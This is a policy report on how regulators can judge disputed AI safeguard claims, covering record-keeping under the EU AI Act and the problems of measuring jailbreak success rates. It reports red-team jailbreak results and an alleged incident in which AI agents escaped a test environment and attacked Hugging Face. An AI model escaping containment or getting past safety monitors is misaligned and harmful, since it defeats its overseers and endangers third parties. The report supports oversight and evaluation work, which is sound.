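# The evidence a regulator needs to rule on disputed AI safeguard claims

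## What a regulator has to decide when a safeguard claim is disputed

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI model from causing harm or helping someone cause it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model writes back, watch accounts for signs of abuse, and limit who may use the riskiest functions. OpenAI used all four when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, describes refusal training, a two-stage monitor that checks prompts and answers for hacking content, a strike system for accounts, and identity checks for people who often ask for advanced hacking help.

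A safeguard claim is a developer's statement that its safeguards reach a stated level. Developers make these claims in system cards, safety frameworks (published plans for handling severe risks), documents they give to regulators, and publicity. Usually the same company designs the safeguard, tests it and writes up the result, and outsiders see only a summary. A dispute begins when an outside tester gets past a safeguard, when a watchdog compares a developer's promises with its release, or when an incident causes harm. The dispute may then go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, or to a state attorney general in the United States.

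### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to safeguards against "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under that framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

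Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework requires at the High level. These guard against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were required only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided for long periods, and that this model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous, and had put a note about it in the system card. It also conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy measures. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore could not prove the model lacked this ability, especially since an earlier, weaker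 OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling on the accusation appears to have followed. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project on the accuser's side, observes that no independent body exists to settle such a disagreement before a model ships. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Critics told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had reached "Critical", the top level of its framework, which requires further safeguards before development continues.

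The July attack led California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to open a formal investigation, serve a subpoena in September and sue OpenAI in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and asked anyone with information to come forward. The suit rests on unfair-competition and nuisance law. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI, however, told reporters that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major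 laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the allegation about the subpoenas is right, a regulator with formal powers, investigating a serious incident, still had to go to court without most of the record it wanted.

### Four questions inside one ruling

A regulator has to establish what safeguards were in place and when, how well they worked, what better safeguards were available at that date, and what the developer knew. Whether the safeguards were good enough is too broad a question to answer directly from records. Some of the findings may favor the developer while others do not. For example, a filter may have worked well but gone live too late, a week after release, or it may have been weak but still the best available at the time.

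A regulator first has to decide which version of a system was tested and which was in use at the time in question, because test results apply only to the version tested. The two red-teaming campaigns in OpenAI's card (red-teaming is testing in which people try to make a safeguard fail) ran on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2-thinking in December 2025 and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January 2026. OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration a few times during the campaigns and later revised its policy on what counts as harmful. It judged that a newer model would probably not change the results much, which may well be right but was not tested. Gallagher describes a similar case at Google. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that the mode still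 ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing safety evaluations applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, from which the Midas Project inferred that users had been on a new model all along. A benchmark score can only raise that suspicion, but version histories, configuration files and dated deployment logs would show which model was running.

To judge how well a safeguard worked, the regulator can use test protocols, raw red-team results, attack logs, incident data and its own tests. The results usually need interpretation. OpenAI's red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, each a single method that defeats the monitor on every request in a harmful set. They made 21 submissions, of which six worked completely and 14 in part. In a separate effort of 2,151 hours, they filed 279 reports, and expert labellers confirmed 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block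 something it should have. OpenAI took these results as evidence that getting past the monitor takes a lot of effort, though it also wrote that the monitor needed hardening. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built a universal jailbreak with about ten hours of manual work. With up to 200 tries per request, it succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden requests. A critic could use the same system card to argue that the monitor was weak, and OpenAI would reply that the monitor was only one of several layers.

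To decide what a developer knew, a regulator needs records that show who had which information, and when. The useful ones are internal test reports, minutes of the committee that approved the release, messages from outside testers and alerts from monitoring systems. OpenAI knew of the six universal jailbreaks, decided that they did not stand in the way of release, and said so publicly. Bonta's complaint, by contrast, alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Somebody who ignored an alert had read it, while somebody who missed it had not, and only a record of who opened which alert, and when, can show which happened. Under a law like SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about compliance, a finding about what the developer knew could decide a case even if the safeguard itself was reasonably good.

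### Best practice and state of the art

What better options were available depends on whom the regulator compares the developer with. The most detailed text on this comparison is the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025. Providers can use this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, although signing it is not conclusive proof that they do. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's page about the Code.

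*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) distinguishes best practice from the state of the art. Best practice is what providers of the most advanced models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models). The state of the art goes beyond this to the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. Suppose every leading provider uses the same type of filter, and a university group has published one that stops twice as many attacks. A provider using the common filter follows best practice but falls short of the state of the art.

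The evidence needed depends on which standard applies. A survey of what leading providers do can establish best practice but not the state of the art, because the whole industry may lag behind the research. OpenAI's remark that every major laboratory faces the same challenge would carry some weight under a best-practice standard and much less under a state-of-the-art standard (the California court is applying neither). The state-of-the-art standard is also hard to apply, because the limit of current research is not clearly defined and a method that did well in one preprint may fail with millions of users. A regulator has to say how much proof a rival method needs before a developer ought to have adopted it.

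How strict the state-of-the-art requirement is also depends on what it applies to. Signatories commit to having a state-of-the-art safety framework and keeping it that way. When they test whether their safeguards hold up, "including under adversarial pressure", they commit to using at least state-of-the-art techniques. They have to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. So a provider with an excellent filter can still fall short by testing it with outdated attacks. The chapter is less strict about risk measures in general. Appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. The drafters also want to credit providers who reach equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, so a developer could defend an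 unusual design on its results.

### When a claim can be checked at all

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute stalled before anyone reached the evidence, because the two sides did not agree on what OpenAI had promised. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this into a test that comes before any verdict. A claim is auditable only if someone has fixed four things in advance:

- the policy it refers to, and which version of that policy
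- its scope, meaning the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable and have named writers
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

In financial and similar audits, practitioners first ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is available. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before an auditor examines any files. Zhao insists on naming a record's writers because trust in the record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

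Three verdicts are then possible. The claim is contradicted when the records establish a violation within its scope. It is supported when the records show that they captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao works through an invented firm which states that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside. The checkable version of this statement covers only emails with attachments sent in March under version 3 of a named policy. The records are the agent's own log, an approval log and the mail gateway's log, each with a separate writer. One email reached an outside address with no recorded approval, which is enough to contradict the claim if the approval log is complete. For another email, the firm had lost the approval log for the relevant hour. The verdict for that email is undecidable because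 a person may have approved it and only the record was lost.

A safeguard claim is much easier to contradict than to support. Zhao proves this for cases where the audited party writes all the records. If that party could omit a violation without changing how the file looks, no sound rule can find the claim "supported" based on that file. The proof assumes that independent writers record accurately, and nobody has yet tried the method on real disputes. A verdict covers only the claim, and whether the developer broke the law is a separate decision.

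Under this scheme, the ruling on OpenAI's claim to have followed its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex depends on how the framework is read, though neither side's reading makes the claim "supported". On the Midas Project's reading, the claim looks close to contradicted, because OpenAI wrote in its own card that its internal monitoring fell short of what a safeguards report on internal deployment would need. On OpenAI's reading, the claim is undecidable, because it depends on long-range autonomy, for which the company had neither a robust test nor a threshold.

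### The version 4.2 case

From here on, this report uses one fictional example, in which the AI Office has to rule on a disputed safeguard claim. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice releases version 4.2 of its model in the EU on 1 September 2026. It announces that the model's misuse filter "is state of the art and stops at least 99 in 100 attempts to get help with a weapon", and cites an unpublished internal test. In October an outside tester reports that 12 of its 200 attempts got through. The developer replies that the tester attacked an older configuration of the filter and counted harmless textbook answers as failures. The tester answers that it warned the developer about the same weakness in version 4.1 three weeks before the release of version 4.2.

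The announcement contains two claims, and the one with a number in it is the easier to repair. "Attempt" needs a definition before anything else. If the filter stops each single message with a probability of 99%, and the messages are independent of one another, a person who sends 200 of them still has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Developer and tester could both be reporting honestly if one counted messages and the other counted people who kept trying. Zhao's decision rule does not fit either, since it deals with claims about every action and leaves sampling aside, whereas a claim of 99 in 100 allows for some failures. It needs a rule with numbers in it, such as this one:

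| Element | Entry for version 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | The developer's weapons policy as it stood on 1 September 2026, with its list of the kinds of help the filter must block |
| Scope | Version 4.2 with the filter configuration live on that date; 1,000 attempts, each pursuing one request, drawn at random from a set the developer has not seen, over at most 20 messages |
| Records and writers | Attack log (an independent laboratory); configuration history and filter log (the developer); grading sheets (two outside experts) |
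| Decision rule | Supported if at most 4 attempts succeed; contradicted if 16 or more do; undecidable from 5 to 15, or if a required record is missing |

The cut-offs come from simple probability. A filter that let through exactly one attempt in 100 would let through four or fewer in about 3% of such tests, and 16 or more in about 5%. A regulator that wanted to be surer would set the cut-offs further apart or order a longer test. How sure it must be depends on the standard of proof. The claim cannot be decided on the evidence so far. The tester's 12 in 200 is far above the promised rate, but until the configuration history and the graded answers are available, nobody can tell whether that result applies to version 4.2, or how many of the 12 answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

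"State of the art" also has to be rewritten as a claim that can be checked. One version might be that on 1 September 2026, no safeguard in published research or in use at another provider let through clearly fewer attempts in the same test while wrongly blocking no more harmless requests. Without the condition on harmless requests, a filter that blocks everything would win. One documented rival that does better contradicts the claim. To support it, the regulator needs a search wide enough to find every likely rival, and results that other providers may not want to hand over. Either the published number or the "state of the art" claim can be true when the other is false. A filter that stops 99.5% of attempts makes the number true but still trails one that stops 99.95%. If the best filter anyone had built by September stops 95%, a developer using it has a state-of-the-art safeguard but has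 published a false number.

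## What developers must already record, and for how long

To rule on version 4.2, the AI Office needs records that the developer made before anyone disputed its claims. A developer may record far more than the law requires, but it can usually delete the extra records at any time. A regulator can count only on records that a rule requires the developer to keep, and only until that requirement ends.

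### Documentation under the AI Act

The AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots), whether or not the provider has signed the Code of Practice. The basic duty is in *Article 53* (European Commission), which requires a provider to write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to keep it up to date. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request.

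Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*. Every provider must describe the model's purpose, release date, architecture, training data and computing resources. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including results, criteria and metrics, and how they arranged any adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, in the same detail.

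A developer can meet these requirements by explaining how its red team worked and what the team found overall. *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers of models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify how much detail to record. One could argue that documenting a test means recording each attack, but the annex lists descriptions and results, not logs. For version 4.2, the AI Office could therefore expect to obtain the score from the developer's internal test and the criteria behind it. It could not be sure of obtaining records of the individual attempts, which it would need to check whether the developer had graded them fairly.

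Article 53 sets no retention period. Article 54 sets one only for providers based outside the EU. They must appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Providers must also keep the documentation up to date, but they can do this by overwriting the old text. If the developer changes its filter in January 2027 and revises the description to match, the documentation will no longer show what was running on 1 September 2026.

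Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to keeping earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. Some large developers have not made this commitment. The Commission lists xAI as a signatory of only the Safety and Security chapter and does not list Meta. A provider that has not signed the Code must still show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the EU AI Act, but it can propose its own way of keeping records.

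### The Model Report and the file behind it

Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter also write a Model Report, the safety file that they give the AI Office by the time a model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, provided that an interim version comes without delay. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues set out the contents:

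- **The model (7.1).** What it can do, how people use it, which versions exist and how their safeguards differ, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that it receives before a user types anything).
- **The decision to go ahead (7.2).** Why the provider considers the risks acceptable and with what safety margin, which foreseeable conditions would undo that reasoning, and how the provider made the decision.
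- **Risks, tests and safeguards (7.3).** How the provider identified and estimated the risks, all evaluation results that bear on them, how it ran and scored the evaluations, a few random samples of inputs and outputs, every safeguard with its limitations, and plans for the next six months.
- **Outside reports (7.4).** Any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, or the grounds for having used no independent evaluator.
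- **Changes in the wider risk picture (7.5).** For example, that people now find the model's written reasoning harder to follow, which makes some safeguards less effective.

Several of these entries would help resolve the dispute over version 4.2. The evaluation results should include the internal test behind the 99-in-100 claim, since a test of a weapons filter bears on systemic risk. The description of versions should show how the filter changed between 4.1 and 4.2. If the developer wrote that its reasoning would fail once more than 2% of attacks succeeded, the outside tester's 6% figure would, if accurate, call the whole justification into question.

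The entry on limitations may be the most useful. The tester says the developer had the warning about version 4.1 before its report was due. If the report does not mention the weakness, the AI Office would know to ask whether the developer had fixed it, thought it trivial or left it out. The report is also harder to dispute than the developer's own files, because the AI Office has held a copy since the release.

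The Model Report is still the developer's account of its own work. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to document the material behind it, with detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, its evaluations (including their strategies and results), and its safeguards. They must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office on request.

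Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep track of their main risk decisions and, if they rely on a particular best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method to comply, their reasons for choosing it. These reasons are the closest thing in the Code to direct evidence on a "state of the art" claim. However, it is unclear whether developers must keep them for ten years. The sentence setting that period comes before this requirement and refers to "documentation", while the reasons are information to "keep track of", which the developer may compile only when the AI Office asks. The ten years could cover only the descriptions listed before that sentence, which fits the order of the text better. They could also cover everything in the measure, since a duty to produce reasons on request would mean little if the developer could throw them away. This broader reading fits the measure's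 purpose better, and the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose. A developer that wants to be safe will keep the reasons for ten years too.

British practice shows what useful reasons could contain. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, publishes codes of recommended measures for services such as social networks and search engines. A service may use a different measure, but under Ofcom's guidance it should record that measure and how it meets the legal duty. This record is easier to check than the EU version, because Ofcom has already named the measure that the service chose not to use. The EU Code mostly leaves the choice of safeguard open, so a developer has to identify the alternatives itself. For version 4.2, a good record would name the filters that the developer considered in the summer of 2026, give their results on the same test, and explain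 the choice. A general claim such as "We use industry-leading classifiers" would not help anyone decide whether a better filter existed on 1 September.

### State law in the United States

California's SB 53 requires developers to keep a narrower set of records. Developers may redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages from the safety documents the law requires them to publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, that rule would cover any passage OpenAI redacted from its published framework. It would cover the raw results of the proxy tests behind the company's view that the model lacked long-range autonomy only if OpenAI had put those results in a published document and then redacted them.

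New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), as introduced in the text published by the State Senate, would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results used in any assessment of a frontier model, "as and when reasonably possible". Developers would have had to make the records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and keep them for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still required records detailed enough to replicate the tests.

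Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she signed the amendment in March 2026 and it takes effect in January 2027, replacing much of the text with that of California's law but keeping several original provisions. The law firm Davis Polk sums up the final duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk management documents and reporting safety incidents.

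Test records are missing from that summary, which suggests that lawmakers may have dropped the replication duty. The summary is only one sentence long, though, so confirming whether the duty remains requires checking the amended Act itself. If lawmakers did drop it, New York's Department of Financial Services might be able to restore something like it, since the amended Act gives the department broad rulemaking power.

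A duty to make tests replicable would be useful, but it would not replace an attack log. Another laboratory could use the records to repeat the same kind of test. If its result differed, it could not tell whether the developer had graded the model's answers generously, whether the model had since changed, or whether the difference was due to chance.

### How long the power to fine lasts

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs the European Commission's proceedings against providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 10, the Commission can fine a provider within five years of the conduct in question. If the provider continues or repeats the conduct, the five years start on the day it ends.

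The Commission can restart the five years by taking a step in its investigation, such as requesting documents, asking for access to the model, inviting the provider to a structured dialogue or opening proceedings. Even with restarts, its power to fine expires after ten years at the latest, plus any time during which its decision is before the EU's Court of Justice. Under Article 11, it has five years to collect a fine once the decision is final.

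Suppose the filter in version 4.2 falls short of what the AI Act requires until the developer withdraws the model on 1 September 2032. If the Commission takes no action, its power to fine ends on 1 September 2037. If it asks for documents on 1 June 2037, a new five-year period runs to 1 June 2042. Another request could extend the period again, but only to 1 September 2042. But the developer could have deleted its evaluation documentation in September 2036.

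In general, developers must keep the documentation for ten years from release, and the Commission can impose fines until five to ten years after the infringement ends. If an infringement continues for more than five years after release, the power to fine always outlasts the duty to keep documentation. If the infringement is shorter, the power to fine can outlast that duty only if the Commission has restarted the limitation period. For a single act on release day, the two periods end together even if restarts extend the power to fine as far as they can, unless a court case adds time.

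An infringement can also end long before sales end. If the developer had installed an adequate filter in January 2027, the five years would have started then, no matter how long version 4.2 stayed on sale.

Developers often replace their commercial AI models within two or three years, although models that anyone can download may stay in use for much longer. The table therefore also gives the dates for a model life shorter than six years. It assumes that someone used version 4.2 to cause serious harm in November 2026 and that the developer finished documenting the incident in January 2027. Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the documentation or the incident, whichever is later.

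| | Infringement ends 1 September 2028 | Infringement ends 1 September 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer may delete the incident file | January 2032 | January 2032 |
| Developer may delete evaluation and safeguard documentation | September 2036 | September 2036 |
| Power to fine ends, if the Commission takes no step | September 2033 | September 2037 |
| Power to fine ends at the latest, court cases aside | September 2038 | September 2042 |

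The incident file is the more pressing problem. The developer may delete it about 20 months before the power to fine runs out, even if the infringement lasts only two years and the Commission does nothing to prolong the case. The AI Office would still have the incident reports it received, but the material behind them could be gone, leaving no way to check the developer's account of how somebody got past the filter.

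The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have committed signatories to keeping earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after withdrawing the model from the market. For a model withdrawn in September 2032, that period would have ended in September 2042, the same date as the last possible fine. The final text counts from market placement, so the period ends six years earlier in this example.

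The final wording matches ordinary EU practice. The EU's guide for manufacturers, *Preparing technical documentation*, says they must generally keep the documentation for ten years from the date the product is placed on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* shows that the AI Act uses the same starting point for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

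The rule suits physical goods better than AI models. A manufacturer puts new units on the market for as long as it makes a product, so it has to keep its file for ten years after the last unit. The EU regulation on medical devices, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, explicitly requires manufacturers to keep the documentation for at least ten years after the last device goes on the market, and at least 15 years for implants. An AI model goes on the market once, although people may go on using it for years.

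For AI models, the starting date can be uncertain. The Transparency chapter counts the ten years from the day the model went on the market, but it treats some releases as "updated versions of the same model". If the AI Office regarded version 4.2 as an update of a model first released in March 2025, the developer could argue that the period ends in March 2035, a year and a half earlier than in the table. The AI Office could avoid that argument by settling the starting date in writing when it receives the Model Report.

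### Whether a developer must preserve records once a dispute begins

A retention period that is too short matters less if the developer must stop deleting records when a dispute begins. Under Article 91, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission can request the documents drawn up under Articles 53 and 55 and any additional information needed to assess compliance. This can include attack logs, filter settings and internal messages, but the Commission can obtain them only if they still exist.

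Neither Article 53 nor the implementing regulation expressly requires providers to preserve records. The best argument for an implied duty is that Article 53 requires providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary. A developer that deleted a log after the Commission had asked for it would have difficulty showing that it had cooperated, and the Commission can fine providers that fail to comply with a request or that supply incomplete information. The argument is much weaker when the developer knows of a complaint but no authority has contacted it yet.

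American law is stricter at that stage. In US courts, a party generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and judges can penalize a party that does not. If the developer of version 4.2 were sued in the United States, the tester's report of October 2026 might be enough to start that duty. EU law has no equally general rule, and procedure differs among member states.

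Interim measures are unlikely to help the Commission preserve evidence. Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets it order them before it opens proceedings, but only if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The likely loss of evidence does not obviously qualify as such a risk.

Whether evidence survives can depend heavily on the wording of the AI Office's first letter. Suppose the developer automatically deletes its filter logs after 90 days. The entries for 1 September 2026 would be deleted on 30 November, less than two months after the tester goes public. A general question about how the filter works would restart the five-year period for fines, but it would not clearly require the developer to stop deleting the logs. If the AI Office named the filter logs, the configuration files and the tester's messages,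 and asked the developer to suspend deletion, the developer would have little excuse for losing them.

### Records that no rule clearly covers

No rule described here clearly requires a developer to keep:

- the complete log of an attack campaign, with the attempts that failed
- the exact configuration of a filter on a given day
- the graded answers from a test, with the graders' notes
- messages from outside testers, and a record of who read them
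- the model itself

A developer might have to keep some of these as part of an incident file or as evidence of a key decision, but in the version 4.2 case the regulator could not rely on that. The rules also don't require developers to keep the model itself. Signatories must protect a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until they publish or securely delete them, so the drafters evidently expected some models to be deleted. Once the developer deletes version 4.2, nobody can run the disputed test again, and the records of the original tests are the only evidence of how the model performed.

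Developers have reasonable objections to keeping all this for longer. Under the Code, the level of detail in documentation should be proportionate to the risk, and small companies have fewer people to do the work. A complete attack log is also dangerous to store, because it may contain working methods for defeating the filter along with the answers that got through. Logs from real use raise privacy problems because they contain the conversations of people who did nothing wrong, and EU data protection law forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it.

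Storage cost is the weakest of these objections, at least for text. A log of 1,000 attempts, each with 20 messages of ten kilobytes, takes up 200 megabytes. Ten million automated attempts of the same size would take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Protecting the material and searching it years later would cost more, but a developer that publicly relies on a test should be able to afford keeping the results.

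The risk of a leak is a better reason to encrypt a log and restrict who can open it than to destroy it. The Code partly justifies the burden of recording so much in advance. It says that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer learns of it, so signatories need to document relevant information beforehand. The same reasoning applies to disputed tests. Without a dated configuration history, the developer of version 4.2 may be unable to prove its defense, even if it is true.

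Privacy is a serious objection to keeping logs of ordinary use for long, but a minor one for red-team logs, which usually record only testers, whose names the developer can replace with codes. The two kinds of log therefore need different retention periods. Developers could keep red-team logs, grading sheets and configuration histories for as long as the Commission can still impose a fine. They could delete ordinary conversations on a short schedule, but keep counts of what the filter blocked and any conversation reported as a failure. A short schedule would still destroy some useful evidence, because some failures go unnoticed and are never reported.

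## Test protocols and reported scores

The developer of version 4.2 backs its claim with a score from an internal test. The score is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get past a safeguard, so a filter that stops 99 in 100 attempts has a rate of 1%. Its meaning depends on the test protocol, the written plan that sets what the testers attack, how hard they try and how they score the results. The same filter can score below 1% under one protocol and close to 80% under another, without any misreporting.

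### How testers arrive at the number

Testers start with a list of harmful requests, such as questions about growing a dangerous pathogen. They turn each request into one or more attacks, for instance by putting it in a story or translating it, and send the attacks to the model with its filters on. A grader, such as a human expert or another AI model, decides whether each answer gives the forbidden help. The testers then combine these verdicts into a percentage.

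Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates usually count requests rather than individual attempts. If an attacker tries one request 50 times and succeeds once, many testers record a success for that request and ignore the 49 failures.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of an earlier study that compared two attack methods on Llama 2, a model from Meta. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, and the study concluded that the first was more effective. But the first method had 392 tries at each request and had its most promising answer graded, while the second had only one answer graded. If a single try works 1% of the time, 392 tries produce at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

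They also tested repetition without a jailbreak, sending each of 160 requests 50 times to a smaller version of Llama 2, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one try worked for 83% of the requests. In the study that had published those requests, a single try without a jailbreak worked for 31% of them, and the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

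The number of tries also matters in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, where the UK's AI Security Institute succeeded on about 78% of requests with up to 200 tries at each. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75%. On that assumption, OpenAI could have described the same result by saying that its monitor stops more than 99% of attempts.

The testers' skill and time also matter. OpenAI's red-teamers found a complete universal jailbreak about every 230 hours, while the Institute built one in about ten hours. The two teams may have attacked different configurations, and the Institute's figure comes from a single success, so it isn't an average. Still, a regulator who saw only the first figure would think the monitor much harder to beat than a regulator who saw only the second.

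### What 300 clean attempts show

Suppose the developer's internal test of version 4.2 consisted of 300 independent attempts, and none got through. A filter that lets through 1% of attempts would block all 300 about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, which only just supports the 99-in-100 claim. If one attempt had succeeded, the bound would have been about 1.6%.

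A short test can also make a good filter look bad. A filter that lets through 0.2% of attempts, a fifth of the rate the developer promised, would still let through at least one attempt in about 45% of 300-attempt tests. The 1,000-attempt test outlined earlier for version 4.2 counts up to four successes as support for the claim, and the same filter would let through more than four only about 5% of the time.

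Chance cannot explain the outside tester's 12 successes in 200. If the developer's figure of 1% were the true rate, 12 or more successes would come up about once in a million such tests. The tester's data fit a rate of roughly 3% to 10%. Either the developer's figure is wrong, or the two sides measured different things.

Even if the developer is right, somebody with 50 independent tries succeeds at least once about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

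Real tries are rarely independent. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the prompt gets better with practice, and one who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on every later request. Both raise the chance of at least one success in 50 tries above the roughly 40% expected if tries were independent. The chance is lower when some requests are much easier than others. If one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but 50 tries at a randomly chosen request have only a 1% chance of succeeding. Account bans also lower the chance, at least until the attacker opens another account.

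Dependence between attempts can also weaken the evidence from the clean run. If the testers wrote 30 prompts and made ten trivial variants of each, and the variants of each prompt always had the same result, they learned no more than they would have from 30 attempts. The upper bound would then be nearly 10%.

### Harmless requests and mistaken graders

A test also goes wrong if its requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answered it lost points for safety. They also reviewed ten requests in the set's political activities category and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might violate it in seven and would not in two. A developer could make the opposite mistake by filling its test with crude requests that any filter would catch.

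Graders make errors of two kinds: they miss harmful answers, and they flag harmless ones. The rate that a test reports is, on average:

reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. Because the grader makes different kinds of error on the two systems, the measured rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. This can happen with real models. In tests of one attack, graders often mistook a safe behavior of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

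When failures are rare, harmless answers wrongly flagged as harmful can make up most of the reported failures. Suppose version 4.2 has a true failure rate of 1%, and the outside tester's grader catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 5% of harmless ones. The test would report about 5.9%, almost exactly what the tester found. The developer's complaint about textbook answers could therefore explain the whole gap. A lenient grader lowers the reported rate. If the developer's grader missed half of the harmful answers and flagged no harmless ones, the developer would report a true rate of 2% as 1%.

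Testers have to define success before anyone can measure these errors. An answer that lists the stages of making a weapon but leaves out the quantities may count as harmful under one set of grading instructions and harmless under another. The two sides in the version 4.2 dispute need to apply the same instructions to the same 12 answers.

### False refusals

A developer can usually lower its attack success rate by making the filter stricter, but the filter then blocks more harmless messages from ordinary users. Many filters give each message a risk score and block everything above a cut-off. Suppose that at one cut-off, version 4.2's filter lets through 3% of attacks and blocks one in 1,000 harmless biology questions. At a stricter cut-off, it lets through 0.8% of attacks but blocks 20 in 1,000 harmless questions. If users ask a million such questions a month, the stricter filter blocks 20,000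 of them instead of 1,000.

Samwald and colleagues encourage safeguards that reduce risk without "unduly reducing" useful abilities, for example in biomedicine, but the Code sets no limit on false refusals. A protocol therefore needs to report results for both attacks and false refusals at the same filter cut-off. Otherwise a developer could report accurate figures for both while testing attacks at a strict cut-off and false refusals at a looser one.

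### A scoring rule that changed a result

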